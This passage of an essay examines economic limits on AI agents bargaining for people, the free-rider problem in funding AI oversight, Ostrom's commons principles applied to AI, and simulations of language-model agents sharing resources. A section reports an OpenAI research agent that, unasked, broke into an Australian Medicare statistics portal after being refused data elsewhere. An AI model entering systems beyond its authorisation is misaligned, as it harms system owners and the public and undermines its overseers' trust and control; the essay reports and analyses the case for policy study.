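Ideally they would make a deal whenever the company values the trip more than the resident values avoiding the noise. That would happen half the time, and the gain would average $16.67 over all cases, including those with no deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no bargaining procedure can achieve this if both sides are free to walk away and nobody outside adds money. This is because each side does better by exaggerating. The resident claims to mind the noise more than she does, the company claims to need the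 trip less than it does, and some worthwhile deals fall through.

In the best workable procedure for this case, each side names a price, and if the company's is higher, they settle halfway between the two. The resident does best by asking for two thirds of her true cost plus $25, and the company by offering two thirds of its true value plus $8.33. If the noise would cost her $50 and the trip is worth $60 to the company, she asks for $58.33 and the company offers $48.33, so they make no deal, even though one would have gained them $10 in total.

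With these strategies, they agree only if the company's value exceeds the resident's cost by at least $25. The chance of that is ½ × ¾ × ¾ = 9/32, or about 28 per cent, instead of 50 per cent. The average gain falls by about 16 per cent, to $14.06.

Faster or cleverer agents would not recover the loss, because the theorem covers every possible procedure. A broker could replace any negotiation, however elaborate, by asking each side for its true figure and then doing whatever their agents would have done. The theorem would not apply if agents could prove their owners' limits to each other. But an owner who wants a good price has reason to keep her limit secret, and an obedient AI would not reveal it.

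A loss of 16 per cent is tolerable, since people who can't bargain at all today lose everything they might have gained. Competition can reduce the loss further. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites results showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. A truck that can choose among twenty streets benefits because the streets compete with one another, but a factory whose smoke drifts over a whole town needs every resident's consent, so the residents don't compete.

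Myerson and Satterthwaite describe two ways to get every worthwhile deal. An outsider could pay the parties a subsidy, which in this case would have to be at least $16.67 per negotiation, as much as the average gain from the deals. Or someone could hold people to a procedure even when they expect to lose by it. Both require help from someone with the power to tax or compel.

The starting rights also matter more than they did for the rancher. *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman, 1999) showed that when people hide what a public good is worth to them, whether voluntary bargaining succeeds depends closely on who owns what at the outset. Some ways of assigning rights lead to an efficient agreement, and others do so only with slight coercion. The law's assignment of rights then affects how much harm occurs as well as who pays for it.

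### Clubs, taxes and vetoes

Krier acknowledges that a homeowner might block a deal by demanding an absurd price. He suggests that neighbours form a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the least they would accept, and software combines the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. If the developer accepts, every member receives the same price. Krier argues that members then do best to enter their true minimum, because an inflated figure could prevent the deal but would not raise their own payment.

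When every member is paid the same price, most have no reason to exaggerate their losses, but the member who sets the price does. Suppose three homeowners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000. The lowest common price that satisfies all of them is $30,000, so the developer has to pay $90,000. If the building is worth $80,000 to the developer, the deal fails, even though everyone was honest and $60,000 would have covered their losses. If it is worth $120,000, the third homeowner could claim to need $40,000 and get it. The club could instead pay each member only what they asked for, but then all three would have a reason to exaggerate.

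Krier's other safeguard is a tax on declared prices. Someone who says she would accept a development only for $10 million has to pay tax on $10 million, perhaps every year. At 1 per cent, that is $100,000 a year, which should deter most bluffs. But people who are not bluffing have to pay it too. A widow who really would not give up the view from her house for less than $2 million would owe $20,000 a year, and if she couldn't afford that, she would have to declare a lower price and risk losing the view.

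He also wants any coalition that blocks a project to compensate the people who would have benefited, such as tenants who would have paid lower rents. This might unblock a good deal of housing, but it would replace the neighbours' right to refuse with a right to refuse only if they pay a fee, which some authority would have to calculate and collect. Both safeguards could be sensible policy, but neither is a bargain that all the homeowners would accept voluntarily.

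### Why firms would rather not join

Even a perfect negotiation does nothing about people who choose not to join it. Dixit and Olson (1997) argued in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* that earlier writers had overlooked this. If bargaining is truly voluntary, people first decide whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain with one another.

Bargaining can fail even when negotiation is free and courts will enforce any agreement. In the game where each of 100 firms gains 3 by delegating to AI but lowers every firm's payoff by 0.05, some firms may sign a contract not to delegate while the rest go ahead.

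| Firms that sign and hold back | Payoff to each signer | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −2 |
| 60 | −2 | 1 |
| 61 | −1.95 | 1.05 |
| 99 | −0.05 | 2.95 |
| 100 | 0 | – |

When every firm delegates, each gets −2. If 60 firms agreed not to delegate, each of them would still get −2, so a coalition needs at least 61 members to benefit from restraint. With 61, each member gains 0.05, while each of the 39 outsiders gains 3.05 without giving up anything.

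A coalition of 61 can hold together. If one member left, the other 60 would gain nothing from restraint and would abandon the contract, returning the one who left to −2. In any larger coalition, however, a member would gain by leaving. If 99 firms will hold back anyway, the last one gets 2.95 by staying out and 0 by joining. Every firm would also like to be one of the 39 outside a coalition of 61. An agreement among all 100 is therefore unlikely to form, even though they would all prefer it to universal delegation.

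The partial agreement still cuts the sector's total loss from 200 to 78. But it requires cheap negotiation, because being one of the 61 would not be worthwhile for a firm if just attending cost it 0.05 or more. In Dixit and Olson's model, even very small transaction costs also prevented the efficient outcome. *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (2001) explains that people can't simply bargain over who should bear such costs, because that negotiation would have its own costs and the parties would have to decide who bears those too.

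The 61 signers could pay the outsiders to hold back. Each outsider who agreed would give up 2.95 and save the signers a combined 3.05, so both sides could gain from a deal. But a firm that expected such an offer would have even more reason to stay out at the start. Akira Okada's model gives a better reason for optimism. In it, players renegotiate any contract that leaves someone out, and rational players eventually all join unless the negotiations break down first. This works best when nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. In the game with 100 firms, the signers can no longer pay an outsider to hold back once it has dismissed its staff.

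People may also be more cooperative than the theory assumes. Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, ran Dixit and Olson's game in a laboratory. The outcomes fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicted, particularly in larger groups. Letting people talk beforehand made little difference. Firms' AI agents may not be as cooperative as the people in the laboratory, since an agent told to maximize profit would presumably stay out of the bargaining whenever that was more profitable.

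A tax would avoid the whole problem because nobody has to join it. If each firm that delegated had to pay 4.95, the damage it does to the other 99, delegating would lose it money and none would do it. *The AI Layoff Trap* reaches the same conclusion about its own game, in which a tax on automation is the only one of six policies that produces the best result for firms. Dixit and Olson also end by outlining a form of coercion that would restore efficiency. (A government would have to know the size of the damage to set the tax correctly. If each delegation cost every firm only 0.02, the right tax would be 1.98, and the firms would pay it and delegate.)

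### Rulers and the unborn

Contracts need someone to enforce them, which is a problem when one of the parties is the enforcer. Krier cites the economist Daron Acemoglu on the "political Coase theorem", the idea that people with power and people without it will bargain their way to efficient policies. The idea fails because rulers can't commit to keeping their promises. To get people to build factories and pay taxes, a government might promise not to seize the factories. Once they are built, it can seize them anyway, and nobody can take it to a higher court. People who foresee this don't build them. Similarly, a government that no longer needed its citizens' work could offer them a permanent share of AI profits in return for their political rights, but after giving up those rights, they would have no way to make it pay.

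*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory study, found that participants reached better outcomes when they had more ways to make binding commitments, even if those commitments shifted power from one player to another.

Krier's answer is to automate the scrutiny of government. AI could audit public spending, watch for signs that an industry has captured its regulator, and make bribes easier to spot by publishing the prices of everything traded openly. This would make it much harder for officials to cheat in secret. But when a ruler breaks a promise in public, there is no secret for an audit to uncover. Citizens then need elections, courts or the threat of a strike, and these must exist before the ruler breaks the promise. The government can also refuse to give the auditor access to its accounts.

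People who are not yet born can't take part in any of these negotiations, and Krier doesn't discuss them. Everyone alive in a town might agree to let its last human doctors retire without being replaced, with full compensation for anyone who minded. People born there thirty years later would live with the result without having received any of the money. The town could appoint an AI to bargain for future residents, but living people would have to choose its instructions, decide how much it could spend, and resist the temptation to overrule it. The unborn people it represented couldn't correct it, so they would lack the individual control that the proposal takes for granted.

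### What has to be in place before anyone bargains

Krier does not claim that agents could replace the state. He grants that people must first decide collectively whether they have a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Even with free bargaining, that choice affects how much harm is done as well as who gets richer. A poor farmer who needs cash may sell a factory the right to pollute his land for little money, whereas a rich landowner might demand so much that the factory installs filters instead. People also tend to demand more to give up something they own than they would have paid for it. Krier would start from the rights that centuries of law have produced and change them through democratic politics, which he thinks agents could improve.

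Krier also grants that courts must make the trucking company pay its clean air fee. One reader on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, worried that someone with a more powerful agent could trick the payment system or bribe the enforcer. Krier proposes public vouchers so that poor people can afford a decent agent, which would narrow the gap in power between agents but not close it.

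Krier accepts that some risks cannot be priced. A person who intends to release a deadly pathogen does not want a deal, and no sum would compensate everyone for the end of civilization. He leaves such cases to the state, which would forbid certain actions outright and let agents bargain only within those limits.

The loss of human control over AI is hard to place on either side of that limit. One bank's decision to dismiss its last experienced loan officers could be given a price, like a truck's diesel fumes, but a thousand such decisions may be as hard to reverse as the release of a pathogen. Agents that price each decision separately would not account for this difference unless someone had decided how many such decisions society could tolerate.

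The proposal could therefore take over much of what governments now do badly, such as setting one noise limit for everyone, and leave people more time for the decisions that only they can make together. But it depends on those decisions, because people need a way to assign rights, enforce contracts, tax holdouts and forbid what they can't price before the agents can start work. They also need to keep that ability to change the rules later. Shahidi and colleagues likewise conclude that the effect of AI agents will depend critically on collective choices about their design, the markets they use and the rules they must follow.

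Much of what such bargaining needs already exists within a well-governed country. Far less of it exists between countries, though Krier hopes that the same methods may one day help to settle their disputes. If one country's AI industry endangers people in another, agents for the two countries could quickly draft a treaty. But the people in danger would start with no agreed right to be safe from that industry, and no court could reliably make the first country keep its word.

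## The ability to oversee AI as a public good

Even with a court to enforce it, a treaty between two countries about AI would do little if neither could tell what the other's AI was doing. Within a country, a government can't tax or forbid a harm it doesn't know about. Oversight capacity is the people, information, methods and legal authority that let a society see what AI is doing overall and change it. It supplies the first and last steps in the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.

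Suppose a government suspects that its country's banks, taken together, are using AI in a way that cuts farmers off from credit. To investigate, it would need incident data (records of cases where the systems went wrong), testing by people who do not work for the banks or their suppliers, and measures of human influence, such as how often a loan officer can still overrule the system. It would also need trained people to interpret this evidence, and the legal power to make banks change their systems or switch them off.

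Each bank will pay for some of this work itself. A bank whose AI turns away good customers loses money, so it has a reason to test the AI and fix it. It has much less reason to find out whether four banks with four different suppliers are all turning away the same farmers, because no one is responsible for the systems' combined effect.

Knowledge of the combined effect is largely a public good, because it is hard to keep people from benefiting from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A published finding that a popular lending system misjudges farmers is as useful to a bank that paid nothing for the research as to one that funded all of it. The concept doesn't fit oversight perfectly, because governments and companies can keep findings secret and an inspector can visit only one bank at a time. It is useful for oversight mainly because it explains who will pay. *Examining AI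 Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) treats it as an open question whether, and how, the concept helps with advanced AI more broadly.

### Measuring human influence

Of the five parts, measures of human influence bear most directly on collective control and are probably the least developed. Statistical agencies publish labour's share of income, but this covers only the influence people get from wages. Kulveit and colleagues suggest also tracking AI's share of economic output, separately from labour's and capital's, and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

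A person can approve a decision without influencing it, so counting decisions is not enough. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that an organization may keep human oversight in name while its reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to do the job. A reviewer with 400 loan recommendations to review in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If she approves them all, the recommendations may all be sound, or she may have stopped checking them. Her employer could find out by adding 20 recommendations with known errors to her queue and counting how many she catches.

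Such a test would help to measure what Kasneci and Kasneci call calibration debt, the growing gap between how much people rely on AI and how much reliance independent checks would justify. Their paper proposes a framework but does not estimate the size of the gap anywhere. A fuller measure would also have to test whether people could change course, for example by having a hospital run for a week without its AI. One hospital could do this for its own benefit. A national figure would require many hospitals to run the same test and publish the results, but hospitals that did badly would have a reason not to publish.

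### How much oversight is worth paying for

In 1954, the economist Paul Samuelson stated the condition for providing the right amount of a public good in a paper of two and a half pages (Pickhardt 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”*). Erik Lindahl and Howard Bowen had both reached the condition earlier (Bergstrom 2002, *Allocation and Distribution*).

Suppose n parties together spend G dollars on oversight, and party i gains Bᵢ(G) from it. The group's net gain is everyone's gains minus the cost:

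B₁(G) + B₂(G) + … + Bₙ(G) − G

One more dollar raises party i's gain by B′ᵢ(G), the slope of its gain at that point. As long as these increases add up to more than a dollar, the group benefits from spending more. Once they add up to less, it has spent too much. The best amount is therefore where

B′₁(G) + B′₂(G) + … + B′ₙ(G) = 1

This is Samuelson's condition. For a loaf of bread, by contrast, only the buyer's gain has to cover the price, because only the buyer eats it.

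Now suppose 100 parties, such as firms or countries, each gain 2√G. One more dollar is worth 1/√G to each of them and 100/√G to the group. The group should keep spending until 100/√G = 1, which gives G = 10,000. But a party deciding alone stops when 1/√G = 1, which gives G = 1. Raising the total from 1 dollar to 2 would be worth about 83 dollars to the group, but only about 83 cents to the party that paid the extra dollar.

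If each party paid 100, they would reach the best total of 10,000, and each would gain 200. But if one party kept its 100, its gain would fall only from 200 to 199. Each party therefore has a reason to hold back, even if it wants oversight and has an AI that calculates perfectly.

| Number of parties | Best total spending | Voluntary total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 |
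| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

More beneficiaries make oversight more valuable without making anyone willing to contribute more to it. The economist Hal Varian proves this in *System Reliability and Free Riding* for any group of identical parties in which only total effort matters and each additional unit of effort helps less than the last. The gap between the best total and the voluntary total depends on how quickly the benefit of extra effort shrinks, which nobody knows for AI oversight. If each party gained the natural logarithm of G instead of 2√G, the best total for 100 parties would be 100 times the voluntary total of 1, rather than 10,000 times.

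The gap also shrinks if one party has much more at stake than the rest. If one of the 100 gained 20√G, it would spend 100 alone, and the other 99 would each gain 20 without spending anything. In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Scott Barrett finds that such asymmetries among countries make public goods easier to supply. A country with a large AI industry might therefore pay for research that benefits everyone, though it would choose research that suited its own needs.

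Under Samuelson's condition, the efficient amount of a public good can depend on how private spending is divided. In one of Bergstrom's examples, Claude and Dorothy split a combined wealth of 100 between private spending and a public good that Claude cares about more than Dorothy does. If they have equal amounts left for private spending, the efficient amount of the public good is 60. It rises towards 67 if nearly all the private spending goes to Claude, and falls towards 50 if nearly all of it goes to Dorothy. The efficient amount of oversight could therefore fall just because money moved from people who valued it highly to organizations that did not.

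### When the weakest or strongest contributor matters most

In the example with 100 parties, a dollar buys the same amount of oversight whoever spends it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the supply of a public good can instead depend on the smallest contribution or on the largest. Varian illustrates this with the defence of a city. If the builders all strengthen one wall, the city's safety depends on their total effort. If each builds one stretch of the wall, the attackers will come over the lowest stretch. If the city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

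Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest contributor, because the virus could have spread again from any country that still had it. According to the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, eradication may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war. Deflecting an asteroid, by contrast, depends on the strongest contributor. AI Impacts (2016) expects that some country would do it alone, since at least one probably has the means and enough reason to.

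The strongest-contributor case has the same free-rider problem as the total-effort case. If only the largest contribution counted in the example with 100 parties, one party would have to spend 10,000 to gain 200, so it would need money from the others. Where the smallest contribution counts, a party gains nothing by free riding, because cutting its effort also cuts its own benefit. Suppose oversight is only as good as the least careful party's effort, x, and everyone gains 2√x. The best effort is then 1 each, and a party will choose 1 if it trusts all the others to do the same. But if it expects one of them to do nothing, it will do nothing too.

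Differences between parties cause a more serious problem. If one of the 100 gains only half as much from oversight as the others, it will make an effort of 0.25, and the others have no reason to do more. Raising everyone's effort to 0.99 would leave the reluctant party about 0.25 worse off overall and the other 99 about 25 better off in total. The 99 could easily compensate it for cooperating, although other parties might then pretend to be reluctant.

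*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested these predictions in the laboratory. As predicted, people free rode least when the smallest contribution determined how much of the public good everyone got, and most when the largest did.

The parts of oversight differ in the same way, so no single remedy will suit all of them.

| Part of oversight | What it mostly depends on | Reason |
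|---|---|---|
| Incident data | Total effort | Every report adds to the record |
| Methods of testing AI | Strongest contributor | Everyone can use the best published method |
| Testing of all powerful models | Weakest contributor | One dangerous model that nobody tested may be enough to cause a disaster |
| Measures of human influence | Strongest contributor for the method, total effort for the figures | One team can devise a measure, but many have to collect the data |
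| Trained people | Total effort | Each inspector can examine only so much |
| Legal power to intervene | Weakest contributor | Developers may move to the country with the least power over them |

This classification is approximate. A company that reports nothing leaves a gap in the incident data, and the missing incidents may be the worst ones. A large country can partly make up for weak laws elsewhere by regulating what foreign developers sell to its citizens. Still, the table suggests that one government could pay for better tests but could not by itself ensure that everyone used them.

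Barrett's *Why cooperate?* adds public goods that depend on mutual restraint, in which countries agree on what not to do. A pause in AI development would be one, and oversight would let each country check that the others were keeping to it.

### A breach that one company knew about

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website, though nobody had asked it to. The website publishes statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent had already failed to get unpublished data from another agency. Emails and text messages that the government later gave parliament, reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show how long news of the breach took to spread.

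| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 92 |

OpenAI emailed an address meant for tips from the public, and the agency's staff did not see the email until the next afternoon. They confirmed the weakness in the portal four days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the breach on 23 September, and the first reports disagreed about when it happened. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dated it to 18 July.

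The direct harm was small. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), the agent saw aggregated medical statistics and no individual's records. But the breach illustrates how private companies can hold information that the public needs. OpenAI knew about it for at least 29 days before the government did. During that time, officials could not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere or ask whether other companies' agents had done the same. The breach is not an example of the aggregation gap, because the agent did something its owner had not intended.

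Telling them would have taken OpenAI almost no staff time. But disclosure exposes a company to embarrassment and possible prosecution, which matter more than the staff time, while the benefit goes mostly to other people. That gives any company a reason to delay, though the documents do not establish that this was OpenAI's reason. The last nine days had nothing to do with the company's incentives; a government can make little use of information until it reaches someone who can act on it.

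### Reporting duties, audits and budgets in 2026

Governments have begun to require some of this information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the threshold.

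A short deadline helps only if the law covers the incident. California defines a critical safety incident mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a similar break-in that hurt nobody might not qualify.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

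Australia plans to go further. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalize companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models by the AI Safety Institute. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), covers "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents, but is only to "consider" mandatory reporting. The government has not published the review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The public can therefore pay for oversight without seeing its findings.

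The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked about the people who would do the testing, "Where are those people in the plan?" Money is part of the difficulty. In 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Worldwide investment in AI is on course to reach hundreds of billions of dollars in 2026, more than the annual output of one of the world's 30 largest economies. The comparison is rough, because the British figure was start-up funding and inspecting something costs far less than building it. But inspectors and builders need many of the same skills, so public institutes have to compete with the industry for staff.

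These laws and plans mainly concern individual developers and their systems. An auditor could approve every lending system in the country, and no company would have an incident to report, even as the banks together stopped lending to farmers. To detect that, someone would have to combine the banks' records and compare them with what people wanted from the banks.

### Self-interest, liability and cheaper oversight

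Companies do pay for a good deal of oversight voluntarily. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach, which Australia's security agencies had missed, by reviewing billions of its agents' test and training runs. ABC News reports that the company was already introducing a new system for investigating and disclosing such behaviour when the breach became public. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to Australian parliamentarians in October and described further safeguards. A developer whose agents break into government websites risks losing customers and facing new laws, so it has good reason to look for such cases.

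This argument is strongest when an AI disobeys, because its owner and the public then both want to know about it. It is much weaker when every AI obeys. For example, a bank whose system profitably avoids lending to farmers has nothing to fix, and even a very responsible bank might never look at the combined effect of many banks' systems doing the same.

The law could give companies a stronger self-interest in overseeing AI by making them pay for the harm they do. Varian shows that where total effort matters, whoever can prevent a failure most cheaply should be fined the amount it costs everyone else. If one of the 100 parties had to bear everyone's losses from poor oversight, it would count all 100 gains as its own and spend 10,000. Where the weakest contributor matters, Varian favours a negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it took less care than a court considers adequate. Australia's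 review suggested a similar standard, under which developers would commit a criminal offence if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from doing harm.

But a court can punish a company only after someone has discovered the harm and traced it to that company. Liability therefore depends on incident data and works best when the culprit can be identified. If a thousand firms each dismiss a few experts until nobody can check the AI, it is hard to say which firm was negligent.

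A more hopeful argument is that AI will make oversight so cheap that free riding hardly matters. An AI can read a million incident reports, and a group of citizens could afford an analysis that used to require a ministry. In the example with 100 parties, suppose the price of a unit of oversight falls from $1 to 1 cent. A party acting alone would then buy 10,000 units for $100, which was the best amount for the whole group at the old price. The best amount would rise to 100 million units, so the voluntary amount would still be a tiny fraction of it. But everyone would be much better off, and they might reasonably stop worrying about the shortfall.

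That result depends on the amount of AI activity staying the same. If AI made oversight a hundred times cheaper but also created a hundred times as much activity to oversee, most of the gain could disappear. Overseers also need access to the data. However good its AI was, the Australian government could not have searched OpenAI's internal records in July without the company's permission or a law that required access. AI overseers may also share blind spots with the systems they check, as the research on correlated errors suggests.

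Cheaper AI would therefore help most with analysing data and devising tests. It could also help to train people, but it would not give anyone the legal power to intervene. A national government can create that power by passing a law, and can pay its inspectors with compulsory taxes. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods points out that there is no world government to do either, so an agreement between countries has to give each one its own reasons to keep contributing.

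## Lessons from communities that govern shared resources

Some groups keep their members contributing to a shared resource without a government to compel them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation water. She found that users had often avoided a tragedy of the commons by making and enforcing their own rules, without the private ownership or state control that scholars had usually recommended. Many of these arrangements have lasted for centuries, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

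*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) describes how farmers in the Taos Valley in New Mexico share water through communal ditches called acequias. When water is plentiful, members receive it in proportion to the land they own, and owe maintenance work in the same proportion. When water is scarce, the farmers change this rule so that every member gets enough to survive. They water one stretch of land at a time, so neighbours can easily see who is taking water. Courts have settled disputes between communities, and some agreements from more than a century ago are still the basis for sharing water.

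Ostrom's colleagues at Indiana University collected many such cases and looked for the rules that worked best. The long-lived systems shared eight general features, which Ostrom called design principles, but no particular rules.

### Eight principles and a region's radiologists

Suppose 40 hospitals in one region let AI read their scans. They all depend on a pool of radiologists who can read scans unaided and so can tell when the AI is wrong. Each hospital has a reason to leave the training of these radiologists to the others, as Lovett argued about professions in general. To protect the pool, the hospitals and radiologists agree that for certain judgments, such as a cancer diagnosis, a person must be able to check the AI's reading and overturn it before treatment begins.

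The communities Ostrom studied had clear boundaries around the resource and the people entitled to use it, because there is little point in conserving what outsiders can take. The hospitals would have to list the judgments they want to protect. They would also have to include any company that reads their scans remotely but trains nobody.

Rules should suit local conditions, and people should benefit in proportion to what they contribute. Otherwise people find the rules pointless or unfair and ignore them. The municipality of Dhulikhel in Nepal banned villagers from taking anything from a forest, including the leaf litter and fallen twigs they had always gathered, and few people complied. Rules for hospitals that use AI to read scans could follow the same principles. A rural hospital with two radiologists could be required to check fewer scans than a city hospital with thirty, and a hospital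 that left 60 per cent of its readings to AI could owe twice as many training places as one of the same size that left 30 per cent.

Most people affected by the rules should be able to help change them, since they know local conditions and are likely to notice when a rule stops working. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* uses this principle to distinguish a commons from a firm, where the owners make the rules, and from a regulator, whose rules come from statute. The radiologists would have to revise their list often as AI improved. Patients would need a say too, or the profession might protect some judgments mainly to save its members' jobs.

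Few people will hold back if they suspect others are cheating, so someone has to monitor both the users and the resource. It matters whom the monitors answer to. In Nepal's Jylachitti forest, every household helped pay two guards, and villagers supervised them. In Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards, villagers did not supervise them, and overuse was becoming a problem by the end of the study. The hospitals' monitors could record how often radiologists overrule the AI and how long they spend on each scan. They could also have radiologists read some scans without AI every year to find out whether they still can.

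Penalties should start small and grow with the seriousness or number of offences, because a harsh penalty for a first offence can drive out people who made an honest mistake. A hospital that skipped its checks might get a private warning, then public criticism, and finally a ban on using AI for cancer scans. Graduated penalties help only if people enforce them. Three communities in Maharashtra, India, had them on paper, but only the one that enforced them strictly managed its forest well.

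Users also need a quick and cheap way to settle disputes. At Chilika Lake in India, a conflict between traditional fishing communities and newcomers turned violent in 1999, and four people were shot. The hospitals would need a panel that could decide within days whether a radiologist had reviewed a scan or merely approved it.

Outside authorities must let the users of a shared resource organize. A competition regulator might treat a joint promise by hospitals to limit automation as a cartel, so the hospitals might need a legal exemption.

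Finally, communities that share part of a larger system need to belong to larger organizations, in several layers if necessary. One region probably can't make a supplier that serves fifty countries keep a working override in its software. The regional group would need a voice in a national body, which would need one in an international organization.

### How well the principles held up

Cox and colleagues tested the principles against 91 studies by other researchers since Ostrom's book. They rated each study's support for the principles from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.73. The nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33, so much of the criticism came from theory rather than fieldwork.

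They also coded 77 cases, recording whether each community had managed its resource successfully and which principles it followed. Most case reports did not cover every principle, so the number of cases varies by principle.

| Principle | Successes among communities that followed it | Successes among communities that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
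| Clear limits to the resource itself | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated penalties | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
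| Outside authorities let users organize | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Several layers of organization | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

For every principle in the table, communities that followed it succeeded more often. The link was strongest for accountable monitors. About a quarter of the communities with monitors failed, compared with one in 28 where the monitors were users or answered to them. The link was weakest for having several layers of organization, the only principle for which it missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

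The table can't show that the principles caused the successes. A study of 95 community forests in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once their forest was in trouble. People who trust one another may also find it easier both to follow the principles and to look after a forest. Cox and colleagues worked at Ostrom's university, but they took some care to avoid bias. They recorded each study's original conclusions even when they disagreed with them, and when two of them rated a study differently, they used the lower rating.

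They proposed splitting three of the principles in two, for a total of eleven, to separate limits on users from limits to the resource, local fit from proportionality, and monitoring of users from monitoring of the resource. They also agreed with critics that the list is incomplete, since group size and links to outside markets matter too. In their view, the principles make success more likely but do not guarantee it.

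### Language models that share a resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether AI agents can govern a commons. In its simulation, GovSim, five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, learn what the others caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses.

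Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on this game and on two equivalent ones about pasture and river pollution. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all twelve months in 53 per cent of runs, and most models never did. Adding a newcomer that pursued only its own profit reduced GPT-4o's success rate to 33 per cent. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21 per cent. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) tested the hypothesis that instructions in Japanese, as a more collectivist language, would change the agents' behaviour, but found no significant effect.

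Newer models can still overuse a shared resource when they have no way to coordinate. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four agents drew on a shared energy reserve. Each agent was responsible only for its own supply, and could neither talk to the others nor see what they took. The agents preserved the reserve when it could regrow fast enough to meet their combined need. When they needed 20 per cent more than it could regrow, they overdrew it, and between the fifth and seventh rounds it fell below the level at which it regrows fastest.

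The researchers calculated that even agents serving only themselves would have preserved the reserve if they had given enough weight to the future. The agents therefore served their own interests badly, although the result looks like a tragedy of the commons. An AI that planned better for its principal might have avoided the problem without any shared rules, which supports the hope that competent individual AI can close part of the aggregation gap.

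In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested an institution by letting agents elect a leader, whose plan guided the group but did not bind it. Elected leadership more than doubled how long groups survived and raised their total harvest, the measure of social welfare, by 55 per cent.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents sharing a lake write binding laws as short computer programs, test them and vote on them. When there were enough fish for everyone, self-government raised the share of groups that lasted twelve rounds without any agent starving from 52.5 to 75 per cent, though the increase was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. When the lake could not feed all five, the share rose only from zero to 2.5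 per cent. The agents often proposed expelling a member but rarely voted for it. Starting with a reserve of 100 units raised the share to 27.5 per cent, mostly because the agents then voted to distribute the reserve.

Rehm also found that the wording of a ballot strongly affected how agents voted. They approved a law to remove a member 8 per cent of the time when the ballot named the victim, and 55 per cent of the time when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. If people let their AIs vote for them, whoever writes the ballots could have a lot of power.

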